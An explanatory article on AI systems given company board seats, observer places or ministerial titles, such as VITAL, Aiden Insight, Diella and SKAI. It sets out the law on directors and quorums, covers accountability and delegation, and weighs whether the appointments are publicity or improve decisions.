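# AI systems appointed to company boards and government cabinets

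## What a board seat, an observer's place and a ministerial title involve

An AI appointment is the public grant of a seat, office or title to a named AI system. A few companies and governments have made such appointments since 2014. Most of the best-known ones are to a board of directors, the group of people that oversees a company for its owners, and one is to a national cabinet. The positions range from a vote on investments to a right to attend meetings. These appointments are easier to judge with an understanding of what the same positions involve for a human.

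Four cases have drawn most of the attention. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong fund, announced on 13 May 2014 that VITAL, a program for picking life-science investments, would have an equal vote on its investment decisions (*Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member*, 2014). On 26 February 2024, IHC, a listed investment group in Abu Dhabi, gave Aiden Insight a place on its board as a "non-voting observer" (IHC, 2024). According to the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named the virtual assistant Diella minister for public procurement on 11 September 2025, with the promised task of assessing every bid for a state contract. On 2 October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI, which its *First in the Region* (2025) describes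 as a digital independent member of the board with voting rights.

### Directors, observers and advisers

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so this section uses its rules as the model. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Each director usually has one vote, though the company's charter may give some directors more. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without a reason.

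A board can act at a meeting only if enough directors attend to form a quorum. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all the seats, which the bylaws may lower to a third. Once there is a quorum, a majority of those present can pass a motion. At the company Applied Energetics, a man named Farley was the last remaining director on a three-seat board when he issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do either, because one director out of three was not a quorum.

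Directors have duties as well as a vote. In Delaware, according to Gasaway and Winter in *The Board Observer*, they owe the company a duty of care, which roughly means informing themselves and paying attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interest before their own. A director who breaches either duty can be sued in the company's name. However, courts generally defer to a business judgment that a director made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Directors may therefore rely heavily on advice, but they must still judge whether the adviser is competent to give it.

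A board observer attends meetings and may speak but has no vote. The observer's rights come from a contract, usually between the company and an investor who wants to monitor its investment. Observers are common in private companies. The lawyers Gasaway and Winter, writing about the United States, cite a January 2024 survey in which 82% of venture capital funds reported using them. They say observers are exceedingly rare in public companies, which have to publish regular reports anyway. Aiden Insight's place at a listed group would therefore be unusual even for a person. Observers owe the company no duties of care or loyalty. They often have to leave the room when the company's lawyers speak, because an outsider's presence can destroy the confidentiality of legal advice.

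Observers also avoid most of a director's liability. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US appeals court held that a company's observers were not liable, as directors would have been, for misstatements in its share offering documents. The observers had no vote and owed shareholders no duty, and shareholders could not vote them out. Texas Statutes' *Non-Director Rights and Limitations* (2003) is similar for non-profit corporations: a right to attend board meetings brings none of a director's authority, duties or liabilities. An observer who misuses confidential information can still face a negligence claim. The US securities regulator has also argued that whether someone counts as a director under its rules depends on whether they function as one, regardless of their title.

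Some companies also have board advisers or "advisory members". Kantz explains in *Considerations in Drafting Board Advisor Arrangements* that contracts define the adviser's role almost entirely and that there is little case law on it.

### Ministers

A minister heads part of a government, signs official acts and answers to parliament. In Albania, the president appoints and dismisses ministers on the prime minister's proposal, and parliament reviews the decree. Under the country's 1998 constitution, a cabinet act is valid when the prime minister and the minister who proposed it have signed it. Ministers also issue orders and instructions in their own field, which each directs "under his responsibility". The constitution requires every cabinet member to answer questions and interpellations (formal demands for an explanation) from members of parliament within three weeks. Special courts for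 corruption and organised crime try ministers accused of crimes.

If a state contract goes to the wrong bidder, there should be a signature on record, a person parliament can question, and someone who can be dismissed or put on trial. Diella's title did not by itself provide any of these. In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court left the decrees behind the appointment in force but stressed that the use of AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

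### Three questions and an invented board

For any AI appointment it is worth asking three things:

- What formal right did the system receive? This is what the appointment entitles it to do on paper: bear a title, attend, advise, vote or decide.
- What is its working role? This is what the system in fact supplies, such as a search result, a risk score, a recommendation or a scripted speech.
- Who is the answerable person, the human who signs the decision and can be sued, dismissed or prosecuted for it?

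A hypothetical company has six human directors, who must decide whether to buy a smaller competitor for $40 million. An AI system brought in by the company has processed the competitor's accounts and recommends the purchase. The company's home law follows Delaware's default rules on quorum and majorities but lets software hold a board seat. All six human directors attend, and they split three to three.

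If the system is an observer, the purchase fails, because only the six directors can vote and a motion needs four votes when all six are present. The system's recommendation may have swayed one or two directors, but it can affect the result only through their votes, and the six directors are accountable for that result.

If the system is an advisory member, the purchase fails again because there is still no seventh vote. But suppose the bylaws require the board to obtain the system's written recommendation before any large purchase and to record its reasons for not following it. The minutes now contain advice to buy, and the three directors who voted no have to explain why they rejected it. The same six directors are answerable as before, but it is harder for them to disagree with the system.

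If the system is a voting member, its vote decides the matter and the purchase passes by four votes to three. Software has no legal personality, which is what allows people and companies to hold rights and duties in their own name. A claim over a reckless purchase could therefore name the three people who voted for it, but not the system. The claimant might sue whoever supplied or configured the system, but that is a different kind of case and probably a harder one.

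The seventh seat also affects how many human votes the purchase needs when some of the six directors are absent. The table gives this number for each level of attendance.

| Directors attending | System has no vote | System votes for | System votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | no quorum | 2 | 3 |

When an even number of people attend, the system's support lowers the number of human votes needed by one, and its opposition makes no difference. When five attend, its support makes no difference, but its opposition raises the number needed. In the bottom row, only three people attend, too few for a valid meeting of a six-seat board. Counting the system makes four out of seven, which is a quorum, and two of the six directors can then commit the company to spending $40 million if the system votes with them. Delaware also lets a board act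 without a meeting if every member consents in writing, so a system that counted as a member could block any such decision by withholding its consent.

It therefore matters a good deal whether a system counts towards the total number of members, and announcements do not always make this clear. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's own reporting, lists SKAI as one of eight board members, including four independent directors who are all human. A 2026 draft listing document for the fund's railway company, under the heading *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

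A system's formal rights also don't show what role it plays in practice. In the invented company, the seventh vote might come straight from the system's analysis, or an employee might enter it after speaking with the chair, which in effect gives the chair two votes. If the system is only an observer, but all six directors always follow its recommendation without opening the accounts, it has more influence than most people who hold a vote.

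### Formal delegation, actual delegation and the dispute

Delegation is the transfer of a decision to someone or something else. It is formal when a rule makes the transfer. A Delaware board, for instance, may give most of its powers to a committee of some of its directors, and the resolution shows which powers it has transferred. Delegation is actual when the human only confirms a result that someone or something else has produced, whether or not a document records this. Delegation can be actual without being formal, as when nobody checks an observer's advice, or formal without being actual, as when the chair dictates a member's vote.

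Outsiders can't easily tell whether a board has actually delegated its decisions to an AI system. A board that accepts every recommendation may have stopped thinking, or it may agree with a good adviser after proper study. To tell which, an outsider would want to know whether the directors had the time and information to disagree, and what happened when a recommendation was wrong.

Since the first AI appointment, people have disagreed about whether such appointments prepare for handing decisions to AI or leave humans deciding as before. In 2014, io9's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* described VITAL's seat as probably a bid for media attention, but possibly the start of a larger trend. Statements from the fund, Deep Knowledge Ventures, supported both readings. It tied VITAL's equal vote to a long-term goal of software that could allocate a portfolio on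 its own. In Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, its representative Charles Groome spoke of wanting to "draw attention" to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker. In 2025, Nurlan Zhakupov, the head of SKAI's fund, went further and said that technology and people were starting to make decisions together.

There are four main views of what the appointments do. The first is that they are publicity, and the human members decide exactly as they did before. Fergana News reports that SKAI was dismissed as "a publicity stunt". The second is that an AI member improves decisions because it can work through more material than any director has time to read. One expert in the same report expected useful results from SKAI, provided its training data were properly structured. The third is that the appointments make real delegation easier through normalization,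 in which a practice once thought odd or improper comes to be accepted and written into rules. The fourth is that the title shields the people responsible, who can blame the system when a decision goes wrong.

Someone can hold more than one of these views at once. A company may appoint a system for publicity and find that it also reads contracts well. The publicity and normalization views can agree that humans make all the decisions today and disagree only about what will happen in the next ten years. The improvement and shielding views conflict more sharply, because the same recommendation in the minutes can be evidence that directors informed themselves or an excuse for not having done so.

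## The view that the appointments are publicity

The argument that AI appointments are publicity rests on three claims: the company gets what it wants from the announcement even if the system never does anything, nobody can identify a decision that changed because the system held the post, and a human still signs off on every decision.

The human signature is weak evidence by itself that an appointment is publicity. Directors also sign when they follow an auditor's report, and nobody infers that the auditor is there for show. The argument therefore depends mainly on why companies make these announcements and whether anyone can trace a decision to the system. The best test is VITAL, the program that Deep Knowledge Ventures put on its board in 2014. Over five years, the fund's partners changed their account of it.

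### A board seat inside a product launch

The fund and the software's seller both announced VITAL's board seat on 13 May 2014. The seller, Aging Analytics UK (2014), put the launch of VITAL as a product in its headline and the board seat in its subheading, and introduced itself as a new business. The fund, Deep Knowledge Ventures, added in its own release that Aging Analytics expected to license the program to other investors and would publish a free guide to the regenerative medicine sector nine days later. A customer that gives the software a board seat helps a young company sell it more than an ordinary testimonial would.

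The fund also had close ties to VITAL's seller. According to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014), VITAL came from the Moscow Center for Biogerontology and Regenerative Medicine, which Dmitry Kaminskiy had co-founded. He was also the fund's senior partner and headed its board. Ashley Highland appears in the fund's release as head of communications at Aging Analytics, but answered questions from Vice as a spokesperson for the fund. Praise from outside the fund also came from an interested party, Alex Zhavoronkov. He told Vice that the fund had treated VITAL as an equal from the start, and he ran InSilico Medicine, which the fund had just backed.

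The announcement was therefore worth making even if VITAL never changed an investment. The software could still be useful, since companies advertise good products too.

Specialists were unimpressed at the time. Three days after the announcement, the corporate-law blogger Romanek (2014) wrote in *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* that, as far as he understood, the software was not really on the board. He also asked why a board would need such a program when management could run it and report the results. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, told the BBC that an algorithm's vote was no different from a suggestion that the board then votes on. Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning at Oxford, told CNN that VITAL's predictions were a reasonable starting point for discussion, but that a board member has to reason and reach an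 understanding with the other members, which VITAL could not do. Sharkey's and Osborne's remarks appear in Wikipedia's *Articles for deletion/VITAL (machine learning software)* (2020), where editors debated whether VITAL deserved an article.

Romanek's question has less force for a small fund than for a large company. A venture capital board often chooses the investments itself, so the fund may as well give the board a tool for choosing them. Osborne's point is harder to answer. Governance Intelligence asked whether VITAL could handle a multinational board's other work, such as weighing conflicts of interest or preventing fraud. Kaminskiy replied only that the software could in theory make analytical decisions about anything.

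### What the software was

VITAL scored young life-science companies using data on their financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds, Business Insider reported. It also sorted them by technology, target disease and position in the industry, and it covered suppliers of equipment, reagents and cell lines as well as companies developing treatments. It was meant to find patterns in past investments that a person reading the headline figures would miss.

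The data had large gaps. Andrew Garazha, an analyst at Aging Analytics, said in the fund's release that details of funding rounds, patents and trial results were often not public. The programmers therefore used fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with statements that are only partly true. Such a program might grade a company's patents as 0.7 strong, rather than simply strong or weak, and combine several grades into one score. The method is useful when information is patchy, but the score depends on the judgement of the person who chooses the grades and the rules for combining them.

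Aging Analytics UK described version 1.0 of VITAL as using "basic algorithms" with a narrow focus on regenerative medicine. In the same release it claimed that VITAL could predict the success or failure of any biomedical project, but it gave no record of past predictions. Groome, speaking for the fund, told Business Insider that the program was not yet what one would call AI.

Outsiders were never able to inspect VITAL. In the Wikipedia debate, one editor doubted that the software had existed, since no independent source had confirmed it. Another replied that a private fund would naturally keep such a program to itself, and that no reliable source claimed to have had access. The doubt seems excessive, given how many people described using or building the software. But everything known about how it performed comes from people with a stake in it.

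### Two investments made before the licence

The fund credited VITAL with a part in two investments, in InSilico Medicine of Baltimore and in Pathway Pharmaceuticals of Hong Kong. Deep Knowledge Ventures wrote that it had used the tool "to inform" these decisions, while Groome spoke of VITAL helping to approve them. The dates make either description hard to assess:

- In March 2014, Aging Analytics acquired VITAL. InSilico launched on 6 March.
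- In April, the fund put seed money, the first outside investment in a new company, into both businesses. FinSMEs' *InSilico Medicine Receives Seed Funding from Deep Knowledge Ventures* (2014) reported the InSilico deal on 16 April, and Preqin's *Pathway Pharmaceuticals* dates the other to the same month.
- On 5 May, Aging Analytics licensed VITAL to the fund.
- On 13 May, the two companies announced the board seat.

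Both investments therefore came before the licence and before VITAL had a seat, so its vote as a board member cannot have decided either one. The program could still have played a part, because the fund may have had earlier access to it through Kaminskiy, who had co-founded the centre where VITAL originated.

InSilico was about six weeks old when the news of its funding appeared. A program that examined previous funding rounds and clinical trials would have had little data on the company, although it could have compared InSilico's field with others. FinSMEs reported that Pathway had only just launched its service. Aging Analytics UK credited the help of its "experts" when it described the two deals. The simplest reading is that people who knew the sector chose two companies they liked, perhaps after seeing VITAL's scores.

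The story spread anyway. In *Homo Deus*, a popular book about the future, Yuval Noah Harari repeated that VITAL voted like the other five board members. He joked that VITAL had already learned nepotism, because it favoured companies that give algorithms more authority. On the publicity view, this is how an appointment is supposed to work, because readers around the world learned of VITAL's vote without needing to see a decision.

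### What "equal vote" meant

The fund's people disagreed on whether VITAL could vote. Garazha told Vice that it had already gone from helping with decisions to being a decision maker "with the right to vote". Highland said the board would make its investment decisions "considering VITAL's vote". io9 took the fund's release to mean that VITAL would eventually get an equal vote.

Kaminskiy gave a different explanation in an interview with the news site Betabeat, which io9 reprinted. He said that VITAL was an equal member because its analysis would probably be the most important opinion, and that the investors would discuss that analysis before deciding. He answered "No, don't take it literally" when asked whether people would sit around a table with a computer.

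By 2017 Kaminskiy no longer said that VITAL had a vote. Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom* reproduces an interview from that year in which he said the fund treated VITAL as a board member "with observer status". The legal scholar Florian Möslein, in a 2018 chapter quoted in the Wikipedia debate, wrote that VITAL had not initially received an equal vote on all of the company's financial decisions. VITAL was also not legally a director, because Hong Kong normally required directors to be human.

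That looks like a demotion, and critics can fairly take it as an admission that the vote was never real. But Kaminskiy also said in the 2017 interview that the board had agreed not to invest in anything without VITAL's corroboration, a rule that gives more power than a vote. The table shows how many human votes an investment would have needed under each arrangement if all five human partners attended and a simple majority decided.

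| VITAL's position | Human votes needed if VITAL is in favour | Human votes needed if VITAL is against |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser without a vote | 3 | 3 |
| Sixth member with an equal vote | 3 | 4 |
| Observer whose agreement the board requires | 3 | no number is enough |

With an equal vote, VITAL could have stopped an investment only when the five humans split three to two, but under the corroboration rule it could have stopped one that all five wanted. Sharkey's comparison of a vote to a suggestion therefore needs qualifying, because how much a suggestion matters depends on what the board has promised to do with it.

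### Whether VITAL screened out investments

The best reply to the publicity view is that the fund did use VITAL, even though its title was empty. Kaminskiy said in the 2017 interview that without VITAL the fund would have gone bankrupt by investing in "overhyped projects". Around 96% of biotechnology drugs fail in clinical trials. He said the fund analysed thousands of companies and could not find the patterns that made success likely, but found some that predicted failure. It developed more than 50 parameters for judging risk. The analysis also led it to concentrate on companies working on ageing, where the odds looked better.

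This is a believable account of what a simple scoring program might do. It is also a retreat from the seller's 2014 advertising, which presented VITAL as a way to predict successful investments. *Learning to love the bot* (Kahn, 2019) describes the same role. Kaminskiy told Kahn that VITAL had served mostly as a veto, and that the fund did not invest if the program found red flags. Highland had similarly told Vice in 2014 that the board would invest only in companies VITAL rated as good bets. The fund's people described the veto consistently over those five years, although they contradicted one another about the vote.

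These accounts are consistent, which is some evidence in their favor, but they all come from one side. Kaminskiy did not name an investment that VITAL had stopped in these interviews. The 2017 article also credits a team of data specialists at the fund with creating VITAL, whereas in 2014 the fund had licensed it from Aging Analytics. The high failure rate of drugs also makes screening look better than it may have been, because a program that rejected every drug entering trials would be right about 96 of every 100. To show that VITAL saved the fund money, Kaminskiy would need cases where the partners wanted to invest, VITAL's score stopped them, and the company later failed.

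People also controlled what VITAL could veto. Kaminskiy told Governance Intelligence that the other board members might have an idea for a type of company, which VITAL would then consider. The partners had made the corroboration rule, and nothing suggests they could not drop it. A veto on these terms resembles a checklist that a cautious investor promises to follow, which can change decisions without having a seat on the board.

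*How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, published in INSEAD Knowledge by the business school INSEAD, takes roughly this view. It describes VITAL as a faster data analyst whose recommendations the human directors weighed. On that description, the publicity view is right about VITAL's title but would be wrong to claim that the software did nothing.

The title may still have influenced the partners' decisions. According to Kahn, the fund wanted a way to enforce decisions based on data rather than on intuition and personal dealings with founders. Partners who have publicly said that a program sits on their board may be embarrassed to overrule it for a founder they like, so the seat could have helped them stick to the data. This is the most interesting defence of the appointment because it makes the publicity part of how the tool works. But it needs evidence that the partners followed VITAL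 more closely because of the seat, and the fund never offered any.

VITAL's later history suggests that its title did not matter much, though three accounts of that history from 2019 conflict. AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence* reports that in March, Finkel, Australia's chief scientist, told a conference that VITAL was still on the board and that a successor, Vital 2.0, was ready to follow. On 30 August, Landenberger (2019) wrote in *At the crossroads of people and technology* that the fund credited VITAL with better decisions than its human colleagues. Less than a month later, Kahn reported that the fund had shifted its focus and no longer used the algorithm.

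The fund may have stopped using VITAL between those dates. Even so, a human director's departure normally has a date and leaves a seat to fill, while VITAL's was mentioned in half a sentence of a magazine article about something else.

### Four later corporate titles

Other companies have since given AI systems a management title or a place in executive meetings. The law firm Freshfields asks in *WorkLife 2.0* (2021) where to draw the line between a company that uses AI and one that AI leads. In the four best-known examples, the companies all seem to have used AI rather than been led by it, though their publicity suggested otherwise.

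Tieto, a Finnish IT company, announced in October 2016 that a system called Alicia T had joined the leadership team of its new unit for data-driven businesses. This team ranked well below the company's board. Tieto said that Alicia T would take part in meetings and be able to vote, but the announcement gave no example of a decision the system had influenced. Tieto also sold data services, so the appointment advertised what the new unit had to offer.

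Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018 that he consulted the company's Einstein system at his weekly staff meeting, after his executives had spoken. Einstein had no title or vote. Benioff said it had once rated a European executive as unlikely to meet a sales forecast. His account is more specific than anything Tieto offered, because it describes a prediction about one person's work, but it leaves out what he did about the forecast and whether the prediction was right. Salesforce also sold Einstein to other companies, so the anecdote helped promote its product.

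In August 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon named Tang Yu, a "virtual" executive, as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. NetDragon said Tang Yu's duties included speeding up work, supporting daily decisions with data and helping to manage risk. Most of these are tasks that office software does, and NetDragon kept its human chairman, although the title is the grandest of the four. In early 2023, several news stories linked the appointment to a rise in the company's share price. The rise is weak evidence about what Tang Yu decided, because share prices can rise for many reasons, including the attention that such an appointment brings.

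The rum producer Dictador also appointed Mika, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics, as its chief executive in 2022. Mika's announced work included finding potential clients and choosing artists to design bottles, but the company told Reuters in 2023 that human executives still made the major decisions. Mika gave interviews and appeared at events, which a scoring program like VITAL could not do. Those appearances may well have been the most valuable part of the job for a drinks brand.

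Salesforce and NetDragon may have got real use from their systems. Salesforce sold Einstein for forecasting, and a large company like NetDragon can automate much of its paperwork. Such uses would show, as VITAL's screening did, that software can be useful even when its title adds nothing. Mika fits the publicity view best, since the company said that people made the important decisions.

### What evidence would refute the view

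A company could refute the claim that its software changed nothing by publishing one case with a dated score, a record of what the human members wanted before they saw it, and a final decision that differed from what they had wanted. For VITAL, it would have been enough to name one company that the partners had been ready to fund but turned down after seeing the score.

The claim that the title changed nothing is harder to refute, because the evidence has to separate the effect of the title from the effect of the software. Researchers could compare how often the partners followed the program's advice before and after they gave it a seat, or compare funds that used the same software with and without a seat. Aging Analytics' plan to license VITAL to other investors might have allowed the second comparison. Where a system has a formal vote, as SKAI does at Samruk-Kazyna, the evidence could be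 simpler, such as minutes showing that the humans split and the system's vote decided the matter. Speeches, interviews and public appearances such as Diella's would not show that the title had an effect.

The lack of a traceable decision does not always prove that an appointment was publicity, because private funds rarely publish their minutes and an investment that never happened leaves almost nothing for outsiders to find. VITAL could have blocked deals regularly without the public hearing of it. The lack of a traceable decision is stronger evidence when a company has the records and a reason to show them, but still only describes the system's duties. Deep Knowledge Ventures was in that position for five years. It wanted people to believe in VITAL, and naming one company that VITAL had rejected would have done more to persuade them than the board seat did.

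## The view that an AI member improves decisions

Deep Knowledge Ventures defended VITAL mainly as a filter for bad investments. The sponsors of Aiden Insight and SKAI make the broader claim that a board with an AI member makes better decisions of every kind, because the system can read everything, keeps a record of what earlier boards decided, and has no career or friends to protect.

The argument that an AI member can read more than human directors is convincing. IHC had more than 900 subsidiaries when Aiden attended its first board meeting, and no director can study that many sets of accounts. Samruk-Kazyna's directors are short of time too. The board considered 79 matters in 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for that year. One of the independent directors also runs the energy company Masdar, and another serves on the boards of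 ten other organisations.

The point about memory is stronger than it first looks. The fund says it has loaded every board document since 2008 into SKAI, while the longest-serving human director at the end of 2025 had joined in July 2020. If managers propose a project the board turned down in 2012, SKAI could find the old papers in seconds, while the directors might not know the papers exist. The board also issued 213 instructions to the fund's managers and staff in 2025. Software that checked whether such instructions had been carried out would help almost any board.

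Another argument for an AI member is that it has no career or friends to protect. A human director may support a weak project because a friend runs it, or keep quiet about one for fear of losing the seat. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) credits SKAI's "accuracy and independence" with reducing the influence of "human factors". IHC similarly called Aiden's contributions "purely data-driven". This argument is the hardest part of the case to check, because people with careers and friends choose the system's data and settings.

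### Aiden Insight at IHC

When IHC announced its AI board observer, Aiden, in February 2024, the Emirati company G42 was still developing the system with Microsoft. *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* (Elbahrawy, 2024) reports that IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls a $1.5 trillion business empire that includes both IHC and G42. Neither IHC's announcement nor the Abu Dhabi Media Office's nearly identical one mentioned this.

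Aiden attended its first meeting on 6 May 2024. IHC reported afterwards that Aiden had broken down the company's performance measures, described its sources of revenue, recommended ways to increase revenue and supplied a plan to cut costs. IHC did not publish the recommendations or the plan, and gave no figure for what either was worth.

Later, as IHC looked ahead to 2025, it presented a version built by another Emirati company, Aleria. IHC said this version had a dashboard combining financial and operating data from all its subsidiaries, by then more than 1,200. Directors could question it by voice. It also evaluated subsidiaries and made recommendations on labour efficiency, using data generated from videos.

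The table compares the five tasks that IHC promised in February 2024 with what it reported in these two later releases.

| Promised task | What IHC later reported |
|---|---|
| Continuous data analysis | A breakdown of performance and revenue, then a dashboard covering all subsidiaries |
| Risk assessment | Better management of risk, with no risk named |
| Support for strategic planning | Recommendations on revenue, costs and labour, with the contents unpublished |
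| Tracking innovation | A "focus on emerging technologies", with no example |
| Monitoring ethics and compliance | A culture of "ethical leadership", with no finding |

The dashboard is the most believable item. A group with 1,200 subsidiaries has trouble combining its accounts, and directors who can see them all in one place are better informed than those who wait for a quarterly summary. But a dashboard is ordinary business software, and IHC could have bought one without creating an observer seat.

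An AI observer's lack of a career would matter most in monitoring ethics and compliance. An observer that owed nobody a favour could tell the board that a subsidiary had broken a rule or that an executive's favourite acquisition was losing money. Companies seldom publish such findings, so the lack of any from IHC does not prove that Aiden never produced one. But the remarks IHC published under Aiden's name are all flattering. In May 2024 they praised the company for "skilfully navigating a complex financial landscape", and later ones called its 2024 results a testament to its strategy. A press officer may well have written them. If so, they show how IHC wanted to use its observer in public but reveal nothing about the software.

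IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said that the company's executives had "adopted and implemented" Aiden's recommendations. This is the most definite claim made for the system, and it would be valuable if IHC named one recommendation and its result. The claim is also about management, which a board exists partly to supervise. IHC says the Aleria version advised the board while also carrying out tasks, writing reports and managing workflows for the company. A human who did the executives' work and then helped the board assess it would have a conflict of interest.

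### SKAI's first meeting

Samruk-Kazyna owns much of Kazakhstan's oil, gas, uranium, railway and electricity industry. SKAI joined its board on 26 September 2025, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) dates SKAI's first meeting to 17 October. The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chaired the meeting, and the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year.

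The government's account of this meeting is the most detailed public record of an AI board member at work. The chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, reported on finances and production. Bektenov then stressed that the fund must follow its instructions to support domestic producers. SKAI reported that purchases from these producers had grown by 75% from the same period of 2024, to 721 billion tenge (about $1.6 billion at the December 2026 exchange rate). The account gives the earlier figure as 411 billion.

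The 75.4% rise is calculated correctly, since 721 divided by 411 is 1.754. The contract figures are less convincing. The account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025, and 414 contracts with 516 producers for 2024. The 2024 figures can hardly be right, because 516 producers would normally need at least 516 contracts. They also imply an average contract of 993 million tenge in 2024, compared with about 100 million in 2025.

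The most likely explanation is a lost digit. If the fund signed about 4,140 contracts in the first nine months of 2024, the average contract was worth 99 million tenge, almost the same as a year later. The error could have come from SKAI, its data or whoever wrote up the meeting. It matters only because the government chose this report to show how accurate SKAI is, and anyone who compared the two numbers would have noticed the problem.

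Finding two totals and calculating the percentage between them is retrieval, and doesn't require judging what the totals mean. By the published account's figures, the number of domestic suppliers fell from 516 to 497 while spending rose, so the average supplier received about 1.45 billion tenge, up from 0.8 billion. A good director might ask whether the policy was helping domestic industry in general or a few large firms, how much of the increase came from higher prices, and whether the fund could have bought the same goods for less abroad. In the published account, SKAI raises none of these points.

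In its one forecast, SKAI predicted that purchases for the whole year would be well above the plan once the fund counted a locomotive deal with a local manufacturer affiliated with the American company Wabtec. This mostly involved adding a large known order to a total that was already rising, though it was more than retrieval.

The fund's annual report makes SKAI's contribution look even smaller. At every regular in-person meeting in 2025, the chief executive's report to the board included information on support for domestic producers, so SKAI covered a regular item that the board would have heard anyway. This is a sensible way to try out a new system, because the directors can check its answer against a source they know, but it is weak evidence that SKAI improved the board's decisions.

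SKAI may have done more than the government chose to publish. According to the same account, the system can forecast risks and produce reasoned "recommendations and decisions" on every agenda item. If the directors received such recommendations before the meeting, those would be a far better test of SKAI than a percentage read out in front of the prime minister.

### What SKAI's vote is worth

The voting rights that the fund announced for SKAI cover matters including strategy and finance, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025). The railway company's draft listing document, written for investors in Hong Kong, is more cautious. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as an additional member on a pilot basis, appointed by the government, as sole shareholder, to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. That description doesn't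 mention a vote, and the passage headed "Voting" soon afterwards concerns decisions at the railway company.

The two descriptions are compatible, since a pilot member can have a vote. But "additional" could mean that SKAI sits outside the normal membership and so might not count towards a majority. Notices from KASE, Kazakhstan's stock exchange, help settle this. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) lists a board of six after a presidential aide, Kanat Sharlapayev, left on 25 September 2025, the day before SKAI's election. The only person to join in the following three months was Yerbolat Dossayev, on 20 December. That makes seven humans, but KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) gives the new total as "eight people", with SKAI as the eighth. Two later notices also include SKAI in the total.

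| Date of change | Change | Humans on the board | KASE's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | Sharlapayev leaves | 6 | 6 |
| 20 December 2025 | Dossayev joins | 7 | 8 |
| 25 March 2026 | Dossayev leaves | 6 | 7 |
| 24 April 2026 | Nurlan Baibazarov joins | 7 | 8 |

The fund counts SKAI as a full board member when it reports to the exchange, KASE. In April 2026, KASE described the board's six humans and one program as "seven people", and in May the count returned to eight. This reporting does not settle whether Kazakh law permits a director who is not human.

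The board decides by simple majority. If SKAI's vote counts like any other, everyone attends and the chairman has no casting vote, SKAI can change the result in only one situation for each board size. While the board had six human members, SKAI could break a three-to-three tie, like the system in the invented company. Once the board had seven, SKAI could block a motion that four of them backed by making the result four to four.

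Even splits are rare on boards that mostly agree. If each of six directors independently had a 50% chance of supporting a motion, they would split evenly on 31% of motions. If each had a 95% chance, they would split evenly on about 0.2%, or one motion in 470. At 79 matters a year, SKAI would then cast the deciding vote about once every six years. Samruk-Kazyna's directors are also not independent in this sense. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government, as sole shareholder, appoints its members and can remove them early. SKAI's vote would make a difference only if three directors voted against the prime minister, or three sided with him against the rest.

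A vote can be useful without being decisive. If a system with access to all the papers voted no when every human voted yes, the human members would have to ask why, and a written record of its reasons could embarrass them if the decision went wrong. Such dissent would be the best sign that SKAI adds something of its own.

The public record contains no such dissent and no individual votes by SKAI. According to the annual report, SKAI attended six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The meeting it missed was probably on 2 October. KASE reported that the board decided that day to issue ten new shares to the government, and the fund called a meeting two weeks later SKAI's first. The annual report attributes members' absences in general to "objective reasons".

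The board averages just under four matters a meeting, so SKAI would have taken part in about two dozen decisions by the end of the year. One was presumably the election of a new member of the fund's management on 14 November. KASE published the result without the votes, as is normal for such notices. Most boards keep their disagreements private, so SKAI may have voted against some proposals even though no dissent is recorded. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether it evaluates each proposal or approves them all.

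It is also unclear how SKAI votes. The fund held 16 of its 21 board meetings in 2025 in absentia, meaning that members sent in their votes without meeting. Three of the seven meetings after SKAI's election fell in the last twelve days of December, and some of those were very likely held in absentia. A human director reads the papers and returns a ballot, but somebody has to give SKAI the papers, ask it a question, and turn its answer into a yes or a no. The choice of papers and the wording of the question could both affect the answer. The fund's published descriptions of SKAI do not identify who does this or explain whether that person may ask again if the first answer is unwelcome.

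### Whether SKAI is independent of the people it oversees

The main job of Samruk-Kazyna's board is to guide and control the fund's management. SKAI comes from the fund itself, runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, and gets its information about the business from documents that managers have largely written. The fund introduced SKAI as an "independent" member but does not list it among the independent directors. The omission seems right, because the fund's rules require members to declare conflicts of interest and bar them from voting where they have one. A person employed by Kazakhtelecom would have to abstain from a vote on that company.

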